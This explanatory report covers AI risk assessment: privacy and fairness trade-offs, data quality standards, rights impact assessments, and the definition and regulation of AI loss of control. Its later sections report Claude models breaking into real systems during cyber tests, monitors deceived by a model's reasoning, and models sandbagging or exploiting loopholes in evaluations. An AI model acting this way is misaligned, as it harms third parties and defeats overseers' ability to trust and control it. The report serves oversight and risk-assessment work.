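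People can also lose privacy when a system reveals nothing to outsiders. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The system ran risk models over many public databases of personal information and produced "risk alerts", according to the Asser Instituut (2020), a Dutch research centre for international law. Officials at the social affairs ministry devised SyRI in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (Dutch News, 2020).

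On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). A state may interfere with this right if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim. Fighting fraud can be such an aim, but this legislation did not meet the Convention's requirements.

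A fairness assessment would have compared how often SyRI flagged different groups and how often it was wrong about them. Even if those rates had been equal across groups, the government would still have combined the same people's files under the same law. Raising one group's alert rate to match another's would have put more people under suspicion.

### Why testing for bias needs sensitive data

Protecting privacy can make unfairness harder to find. The maker of the hiring tool cannot compare disabled applicants with others unless it knows who is disabled. Agarwal and colleagues warn that AI in 6G networks could allocate resources unequally by geography or type of device. Even to check for regional bias, an operator would need personal data about where its customers are.

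EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so companies can more easily test for gaps between the sexes or between age groups. The original AI Act let only the providers of high-risk systems use data in these categories to detect and correct bias.

The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widened this permission by adding Article 4a to the Act. The article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. One example in the regulation is a tool that scores applications for public permits.

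The use of such data must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and keep them secure, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
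- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

Some of these safeguards could hinder testing. If an outside auditor counts as another party, the company may have to run the auditor's tests itself and share only the totals. If the company deletes the data after correcting a bias, it would have to collect the data again to check whether a later change to the tool has brought the bias back.

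The wording is also open to dispute. Davenport, who leads the working group drafting the European standard on datasets, asked in June 2025 how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary" (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*).

The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of the Omnibus but said in January 2026 that it must not weaken the protection of personal data. The wider permission was one of their main concerns, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The European Disability Forum objected in a briefing (EDF, 2026) that the proposal made sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. The Forum considered this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination.

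The final text partly addresses the danger by applying the same six conditions to everyone. It does less about the missing duties, because under Article 4a the wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias under another part of the Act, but an employer that uses the hiring tool may either collect disability data to test it or choose not to test it.

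### Whether privacy protection harms small groups

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's record can affect the result of a calculation. It makes membership inference harder and reduces memorisation. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and for any set of results S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

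The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5 percent. If ε is 1, including the record can raise the probability to at most 2.7 times what it would be without it.

To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how far each record can change it and add random noise. The model may lose more accuracy on small groups because they have fewer records to average out the noise. Simple counts have the same problem. If the noise typically changes a count by ten people, the error is 1 percent for a group of 1,000 but 20 percent for a group of 50.

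Research in 2019 found that differential privacy reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups, according to *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026). *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an illustrative example, with these figures for a risk tool used in courts:

| | Without differential privacy | With differential privacy (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the majority | 82% | 77% |
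| Accuracy for the minority | 79% | 68% |
| Gap in false positive rates | 3 points | 10 points |

The paper attributes this to an inherent mathematical constraint, but results on real data are more mixed. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) found that the effect depends on both the dataset and the metric. On a standard income dataset, privacy protection widened the gap between groups in accuracy but not in AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks people. On US employment data, it widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy. Gaps in acceptance rates, precision and equalised odds did not consistently widen.

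More data may also help. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* cites a 2023 result that the difference in fairness between private and ordinary models shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records, so ten times as many records would cut it to roughly a tenth. The maker of the hiring tool therefore has no reason to assume that privacy protection must harm women, but it should compare each group's results with and without the protection.

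Researchers know less about whether making a model fairer causes it to leak more, which *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* describes as an open question. This could plausibly happen if a developer gives more weight to the few women in the training data, because the model may then also memorise more about each of them.

### Standards for data quality

Poor data, the third of the four harms, often shows up as low accuracy, but only if the test data are better than the training data. If both contain the same outdated list of certificates, the hiring tool will appear to work well. Data quality standards therefore call for organisations to check the data directly.

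ISO and IEC cover this in the 5259 series, which applies to data for analytics and machine learning:

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Concepts, terms and examples |
| 2 | A data quality model and ways to measure quality |
| 3 | Requirements and guidance for managing data quality |
| 4 | A process for ensuring quality, including the labelling of training data |
| 5 | How an organisation's leadership should direct and oversee the work |
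| 6 | Ways to display data quality visually |

The measures are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). One simple measure of completeness is the share of required values that are present. If 100 of 1,000 applications have no qualification date, that field is 90 percent complete. Part 3 describes how to set up a data quality management system, which should make the data reliable and auditable (ISO/IEC, 2024). According to CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024), Part 4 suits organisations of any type or size.

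The European draft on datasets, prEN 18284, supports the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The project page for DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the draft defines metrics for characteristics including the following four, here applied to the hiring tool:

- **Representativeness:** the records reflect the people who will apply, so a file made up mostly of men would do badly.
- **Relevance:** the records say something about who can do the job.
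- **Completeness:** few values or types of applicant are missing.
- **Correctness:** the dates, qualifications and labels are right.

Davenport's outline of the June 2025 version has separate chapters on raw data and on annotations, the labels people add to the data. A job application may be accurate even if a recruiter wrongly marked it "unsuitable". The outline also covers maintaining and retiring datasets, and "poisoned" data, which somebody has tampered with to mislead a model. It refers readers to the separate European draft on bias for how to remove bias from data, so a provider would need both documents.

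### How a faulty label made a health tool look fair

An instructive case of a bad label comes from American healthcare. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial tool that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Patients it identified could join a programme with dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

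The researchers examined records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool automatically selected patients with risk scores in the top 3 percent for the programme and referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctor for a decision. The tool did not use race as an input.

The algorithm's developer had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An assessor who checked the scores against costs would have found them well calibrated for both races.

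When the researchers looked at health, they found that Black patients at the score for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. This difference did not show up in costs because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper suggests that poverty, unequal access to care, distrust and discrimination contributed to the lower spending.

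Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading, because an assessor might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those selected automatically, so the tool selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for White patients. But they were sicker, and their share of those selected would have risen to 46.5 percent if the tool had required the same level of illness from both groups.

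Equal opportunity difference can fail in the same way. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White patients are equally ill, but only 50 Black patients and 80 White patients are labeled as needing extra care, based on past spending. A tool that selects all the labeled patients has a true positive rate of 100 percent for both groups, so the difference is zero. Measured against actual illness, the rate is 50 percent for Black patients and 80 percent for White patients.

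The researchers also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic illness. The chronic illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model. Whether this matters depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or to help sick people.

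Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if doctors had picked patients at random at each score level. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

Most data quality checks would not have caught the problem either. The spending figures could have been complete, correct and representative of the hospital's patients, but they lacked relevance because spending was a poor measure of need. The researchers could show this only because they had medical records as well as insurance claims. An assessor who receives only the developer's labels cannot do the same.

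### What fairness questionnaires already cover

Fairness assessments give some attention to data quality. The questionnaire in Nishpaksh covers whether the data are complete, represent the relevant groups and are labeled consistently across those groups, as well as historical bias the data may have inherited.

Another question is whether the model's objective is fair. An assessor who took it seriously could have asked the health tool's developer whether spending was a good measure of need. A good questionnaire can therefore find problems that the metrics miss.

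The questionnaire's answers affect the risk category but not the Fairness Score, so if the developer kept spending as the label, the score would still measure fairness against spending. The questions about data are also mainly about differences between groups, so an outdated list of certificates that harms men and women equally may get little weight.

The Nishpaksh paper mentions "data leakage", which in machine learning usually means that a model was trained on information it should not have had, such as the answers in the test data. The mention therefore does not necessarily refer to a privacy check. If the same applicant appears in both the training data and the test data, for example, the hiring tool may reproduce the recruiter's decision about that applicant and appear more accurate than it is.

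The paper does not define "data leakage", but lists it under the model's pipeline and infrastructure, next to the handling of uncertainty, which suggests the technical meaning. None of the tests it describes involve extracting personal data or inferring who was in the training set, so a good rating on this item is not evidence that the tool protects privacy. The planned European chapter on keeping test data independent addresses a problem similar to data leakage in the technical sense.

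### Assessing several rights at once

A data protection impact assessment covers more than a fairness test. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires one when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation describes what it will do with the data and why, considers whether this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and its safeguards. An employer doing this might discover that the hiring tool keeps rejected applications for ten years without needing them.

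This assessment should also consider rights such as equal treatment. In practice, organisations pay limited attention to rights other than data protection, according to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), guidance that the European Commission's research department published in May 2026. The guidance is not legally binding and is meant for researchers who apply for EU funding and the ethics experts who review their projects. It gives examples of how AI can affect rights in 35 articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

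Under this method, researchers rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating reflects how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how severe it would be and how hard it would be to repair (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The method uses no numerical scores and does not average the ratings across rights.

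An average could hide a serious problem that separate ratings would show. Suppose the hiring tool affects ten rights, and an assessor scores the risk to each from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). Eight are low, equal treatment is medium, and privacy is very high because the tool leaks applicants' files. The average is 1.4, which looks like a low risk.

The drawback of separate ratings is that they do not rank systems. If one hiring tool has a high privacy risk and another a high discrimination risk, the ratings do not show which one an employer should buy. The employer has to make that choice and defend it. A single score would rank the tools, but it would not show how much weight each right received.

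Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment from December 2027. They must complete it before they start using a system, update it when circumstances change and notify the authorities of the results. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, opened a consultation on the questionnaire they will have to use. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027.

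The Digital Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment or refer to them. This avoids duplicate work, but a deployer could also carry over the narrow focus on data protection that Mantelero criticises. FRA, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, found in 2025 that many people working with high-risk AI did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. A template may help them cover the necessary points, but it cannot supply missing evidence, for example on whether a tool memorises applications.

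The duty also covers only some deployers. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation, lists them as public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or insurance. A city council using the hiring tool would have to assess its effects on all relevant fundamental rights, but a private company using it to fill an ordinary office job would not, although it might still need a data protection impact assessment.

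## How loss of control and other systemic risks are assessed

Assessors of loss of control check the assumption, made in assessments of fairness, privacy and data quality, that people can correct a system or switch it off if the results are bad. They usually begin with the developer of a general-purpose model, because a dangerous ability in the model can carry over into every product that other companies build on it.

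### What counts as loss of control

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control broadly. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers situations in which people cannot reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if the loss of control is temporary. But the Code deals only with systemic risks, so the problem must be specific to the most capable models and able to spread through the products that use them.

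The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, uses a stricter definition. It limits loss of control to cases where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it keeps emergency planners focused on catastrophes. The paper also distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, since responders can still work towards recovery in the first kind.

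California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) does not define loss of control, but it uses the idea in its definition of catastrophic risk and in its reporting rules. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way this can happen is that a model evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even if only one person is hurt.

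Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found so much variation between definitions that they proposed degrees instead. They quote a US Senate bill that would include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which could describe almost any software fault. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the team reviewed 130 works and found 12 concrete scenarios. It placed them on a chart by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), and divided them into three bands:

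- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity dies out.

The line between the first two bands comes from the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national. The line between bounded and strict loss of control is less clear. If people survived but could never regain control, the event would not be bounded. It would be strict only if extinction is an example of strict loss of control and not a requirement for it, and the report describes extinction both ways.

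Three invented cases show how far the definitions differ:

| Case | EU Code | SB 53 | Safety Report | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruitment agent ignores a stop command until the employer cuts off its access | Only if the fault lies in a highly capable model and could spread widely | No, since nobody is injured | No | Deviation |
| A model escapes its developer's control and does $5 billion of property damage before governments can stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bounded |
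| Nobody can ever stop the model, and humanity dies out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict |

All of these cases involve an AI system that acts against people's wishes, which the Safety Report calls active loss of control. It separately covers passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer manage without it. An employer might dismiss its recruiters and later find that nobody on the staff can judge an application. Researchers can study this gradual loss of skill with ordinary statistics. The Safety Report cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of working with it.

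*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that most definitions of loss of control never explain what control is. It also argues that people can lose control without an AI system gaining any. For example, if the recruitment agent deleted the employer's records by mistake, neither the agent nor the employer would control the recruitment.

### Why a fairness test cannot detect it

A fairness test compares many decisions, often using a record of the right ones, but none of its metrics measures whether an agent obeys orders. If the recruitment agent kept rejecting men and women at equal rates after the recruiter had ordered it to stop, every gap between the groups would be zero and its Fairness Score would be 1.

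Adding obedience as another metric would not help much, because the failures that matter may be very rare. Suppose the agent ignores one stop command in 100,000. An assessor who tried 1,000 commands would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure. If employers together sent a million stop commands a year, they would see about ten failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below one in 100,000, the assessor would need to run about 300,000 tests without a failure, under conditions like those in real use.

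Assessors have no past cases of the most severe scenarios to count, so they look for the conditions that would make these scenarios possible. The Safety Report lists three: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. The recruitment agent, for example, would change its own access rights only if it had the technical ability, tended to do so when something blocked its task, and ran in a system that allowed it.

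The capabilities relevant to loss of control include long-term planning, deception, evading oversight and self-replication. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking early forms of these abilities because assessors can measure them before a disaster. It also points out that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, a cause that testing the model's own tendencies would miss.

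AI capabilities change quickly. In February 2026, the Safety Report judged that AI agents could not work independently for long enough to cause a severe loss of control, but by September Anthropic was describing test runs in which its models had worked for 10 to 34 hours. The Safety Report estimates that the length of tasks agents can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, new models could handle tasks about 3.3 times as long (2^(12/7)) as models released a year earlier, so the earlier models' test results would be a poor guide to what the new ones can do.

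Stix and colleagues think that the science of capabilities and propensities is too immature to build regulation on. They would start with the circumstances of use:

- **Deployment context:** is this a high-stakes setting, such as a power grid or AI research, and could a failure spread to other systems?
- **Affordances:** which tools and resources can the system use, and does its task need them?
- **Permissions:** what may it do with those tools without asking?

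An employer can answer these questions without knowing how the model works. For example, the recruitment agent needs to read applications and send messages, but not to change its own access rights. The approach is less useful to developers of general-purpose models, who cannot foresee every setting where customers will use them.

### The EU Code's procedure

Risk assessment under the Code of Practice starts with the model. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, which the AI Act identifies partly by the computing power used in training. The Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties behind the Code since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

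Each developer writes a safety and security framework that describes how it will assess and reduce these risks. The developer runs lighter tests during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must repeat the assessment until it finds every identified risk acceptable.

#### Identifying the risks

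The developer considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must always include four:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control**, in the Code's broad sense.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
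- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must assess loss of control, while discrimination and privacy are among the examples of further risks to consider. If a new model marked down women's job applications, thousands of hiring tools built on it might do the same. But the developer could leave this risk out if it concluded that weaker models have the same bias, because the risk would then not be specific to the most capable models.

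For each risk it keeps, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

#### Testing the model

The developer gathers general information, such as research, forecasts and records of past incidents, and then tests the model. The right test depends on the risk. For weapons risks, evaluators can run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a harmless substitute task with the model's help and others attempt it without. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Like a fairness test, an uplift study compares success rates in two groups.

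Evaluators can assess loss of control by giving a model long tasks in a simulated workplace and checking whether it stays within its limits and reports its actions truthfully. An uplift study does not work here because the concern is what the model does by itself.

Weak testing can make a model look safer than it is. The Code therefore requires evaluators to give the model the tools it would have in real use and to reduce the chance of sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. Where appropriate, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

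Independent outsiders must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

#### Modelling how harm could come about

Risk modelling connects the test results to actual harm. In one scenario, an employer gives the recruitment agent too much access, the agent takes an action nobody approved, monitoring misses it, and the employer cannot undo the damage. The developer works out what would have to be true for each event to happen and what could interrupt the sequence.

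It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. These estimates can be ranges of percentages and euros, or verbal ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", much like those in an ordinary risk matrix.

#### Setting acceptance criteria

For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

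Under the Code, a developer must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50 percent of a set of tasks related to evading oversight. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the developer would apply those safeguards from 35 percent. The Code sets neither the threshold nor the margin.

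If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

#### Mitigating and reporting

Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, monitoring how people use the model, and giving access to a few vetted users first. The developer must also protect the model from theft, including by its own staff, and from unauthorised copying by the model itself.

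The developer must normally give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report also includes the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Developers update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

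If something goes wrong later, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Serious incident involving the model | Deadline after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

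### What California requires

SB 53 leaves more of the procedure to the developer. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the law does not prescribe the thresholds.

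A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a model. It must also assess the risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The internal assessments are useful because a company may run a powerful model on its own systems for months before anyone else can use it.

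The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. The law counts a developer as large only if its group's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as a limited foundation and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Disclosure does give outsiders something to check, because a company that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

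### How company frameworks scored

Many developers had published safety frameworks before the law required them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

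The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
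| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the most room for quick improvement, because companies could copy what others already do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. In risk analysis, even a company that copied every good practice would reach only 39 percent, which suggests that some methods do not exist yet.

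Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Safeguards against loss of control were especially weak, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes AI risk management, and took their criteria from a framework that one of them had helped to write. Still, vague wording is a problem even for a company with excellent practices, because outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its commitments.

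### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it recognised they were real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

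Anthropic found the first three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of tests with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The company found no other case as serious. Because Claude did the reviewing, this result depends partly on how well it can detect misconduct by related models.

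The four incidents comprised seven test runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts. That rate is useless as an estimate of risk because most of the transcripts came from situations where nothing similar could have happened. When Anthropic simulated the main features of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time. The same model can therefore look extremely safe or very dangerous depending on which situations the assessor counts.

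#### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July. It treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they saw was simulated. By September the company had revised this view and described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

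To test the first explanation, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the transcript and changed the evidence they gave it. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in these four cases, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. This is evidence against the models secretly pursuing their own aims, but their written reasoning may still have been unreliable. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and examinations of its internal workings gave weak evidence that it sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state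 supported.

The finding also comes from the company that built the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for an independent investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident, outside the September assessment, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

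On Apollo's scale, the four incidents were probably deviations, because they did real but limited damage. Whether they are reportable depends on the legal definition. The EU Code calls for a report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 seems not to require a report for these incidents, because Anthropic's account mentions no deaths or injuries, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the company found no deception aimed at escaping its controls.

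### Extending the NIST framework to agents

The incidents would be hard to foresee from the model alone, because they also depended on its tools, instructions and internet connection. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had addressed this problem in February 2026 in its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, a 67-page supplement to NIST's voluntary framework. Bay Area Science's launch notice, *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, explains that agents share many risks with other advanced AI but create new ones because they can plan and act independently.

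Madkour, Newman and their co-authors argue that assessments focused on models cannot adequately address these risks, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). An agent can pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave it. If the recruitment agent's overall goal were to fill a vacancy by Friday, it might decide along the way to cancel the second round of interviews. A test of how well the underlying model ranks applicants would not cover that decision.

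The NIST framework tells organisations to consider how they will track risks that current methods cannot measure well. *Measuring agentic AI risk*, a guide from the compliance company Speeki, says the Berkeley profile adds continuous real-time monitoring, especially for agents with extensive privileges that take high-stakes or irreversible actions. In the hiring example, the employer can redo a ranking but cannot unsend a rejection. If the agent sends 200 rejections a day and the employer reviews its work every 20 working days, a fault could affect 4,000 people before anyone notices.

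Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts of the incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But one type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the systems were simulated. An employer that uses one AI system to monitor another should therefore make sure that the monitor does not accept the other's claims without checking them.

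### Can anyone estimate the likelihood?

Experts disagree about whether a severe loss of control is plausible. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for the UK Parliament, notes that nobody knows how quickly the relevant capabilities will advance or whether AI systems would use them. Stix and colleagues decline to give a probability.

Even a careful estimate can be far off, and a matrix that calls a risk "unlikely" doesn't show this uncertainty. Suppose a scenario has four steps and an assessor gives each a 10 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is then one in 10,000. If the true figure for each step is 30 percent, the chance is about one in 120, and if it is 3.3 percent, about one in 810,000.

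Assessors can still find faults that could lead to loss of control without estimating a probability. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from systems safety engineering. Engineers using it map who controls what, which commands they can give and what information they get back, then look for ways control could fail. For the recruitment agent, this might reveal that the stop button works only while the recruiter is logged in, or that the screen shows "stopped" before the agent has finished sending messages. The employer can fix both faults without knowing how often they would occur.

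Capability tiers also reduce the need for probabilities, because a developer can measure whether a model completes a task. But somebody still has to decide which score is too dangerous, and that judgement involves the same uncertainty. The objection therefore applies more strongly to claims that a remaining risk is acceptably small than to looking for the risk.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

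Under both the EU Code and SB 53, the developer writes the thresholds that determine whether it can release its own product, so it has an interest in setting them high. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. They also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation.

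SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to visibly break than a promise to pause development at a precise test score.

One argument for letting developers set their own risk tiers is that they know their models best, and a number written into law could be out of date within a year. The EU still requires them to make their tiers measurable, justify them and give the AI Office their full frameworks, and the Commission can demand information, test a model or order its recall. This is a reasonable division of labour if officials have the expertise to challenge a weak threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter were worried about whether officials would have that expertise, and supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

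A regulator could also set minimum thresholds and let companies choose stricter ones. The scores support this option, since some companies already make commitments that others call too difficult or do not make.

### What if the tests mislead?

An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The Safety Report describes experiments in which models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. It also reports that models increasingly use loopholes to score well without doing the intended task. In both cases, the result can differ from how the model would behave in real use.

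Ordinary gaps in testing can be just as serious. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misconduct as severe as in the incidents, because the company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added a simulated exercise of this kind, but this test is also limited, because the models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated.

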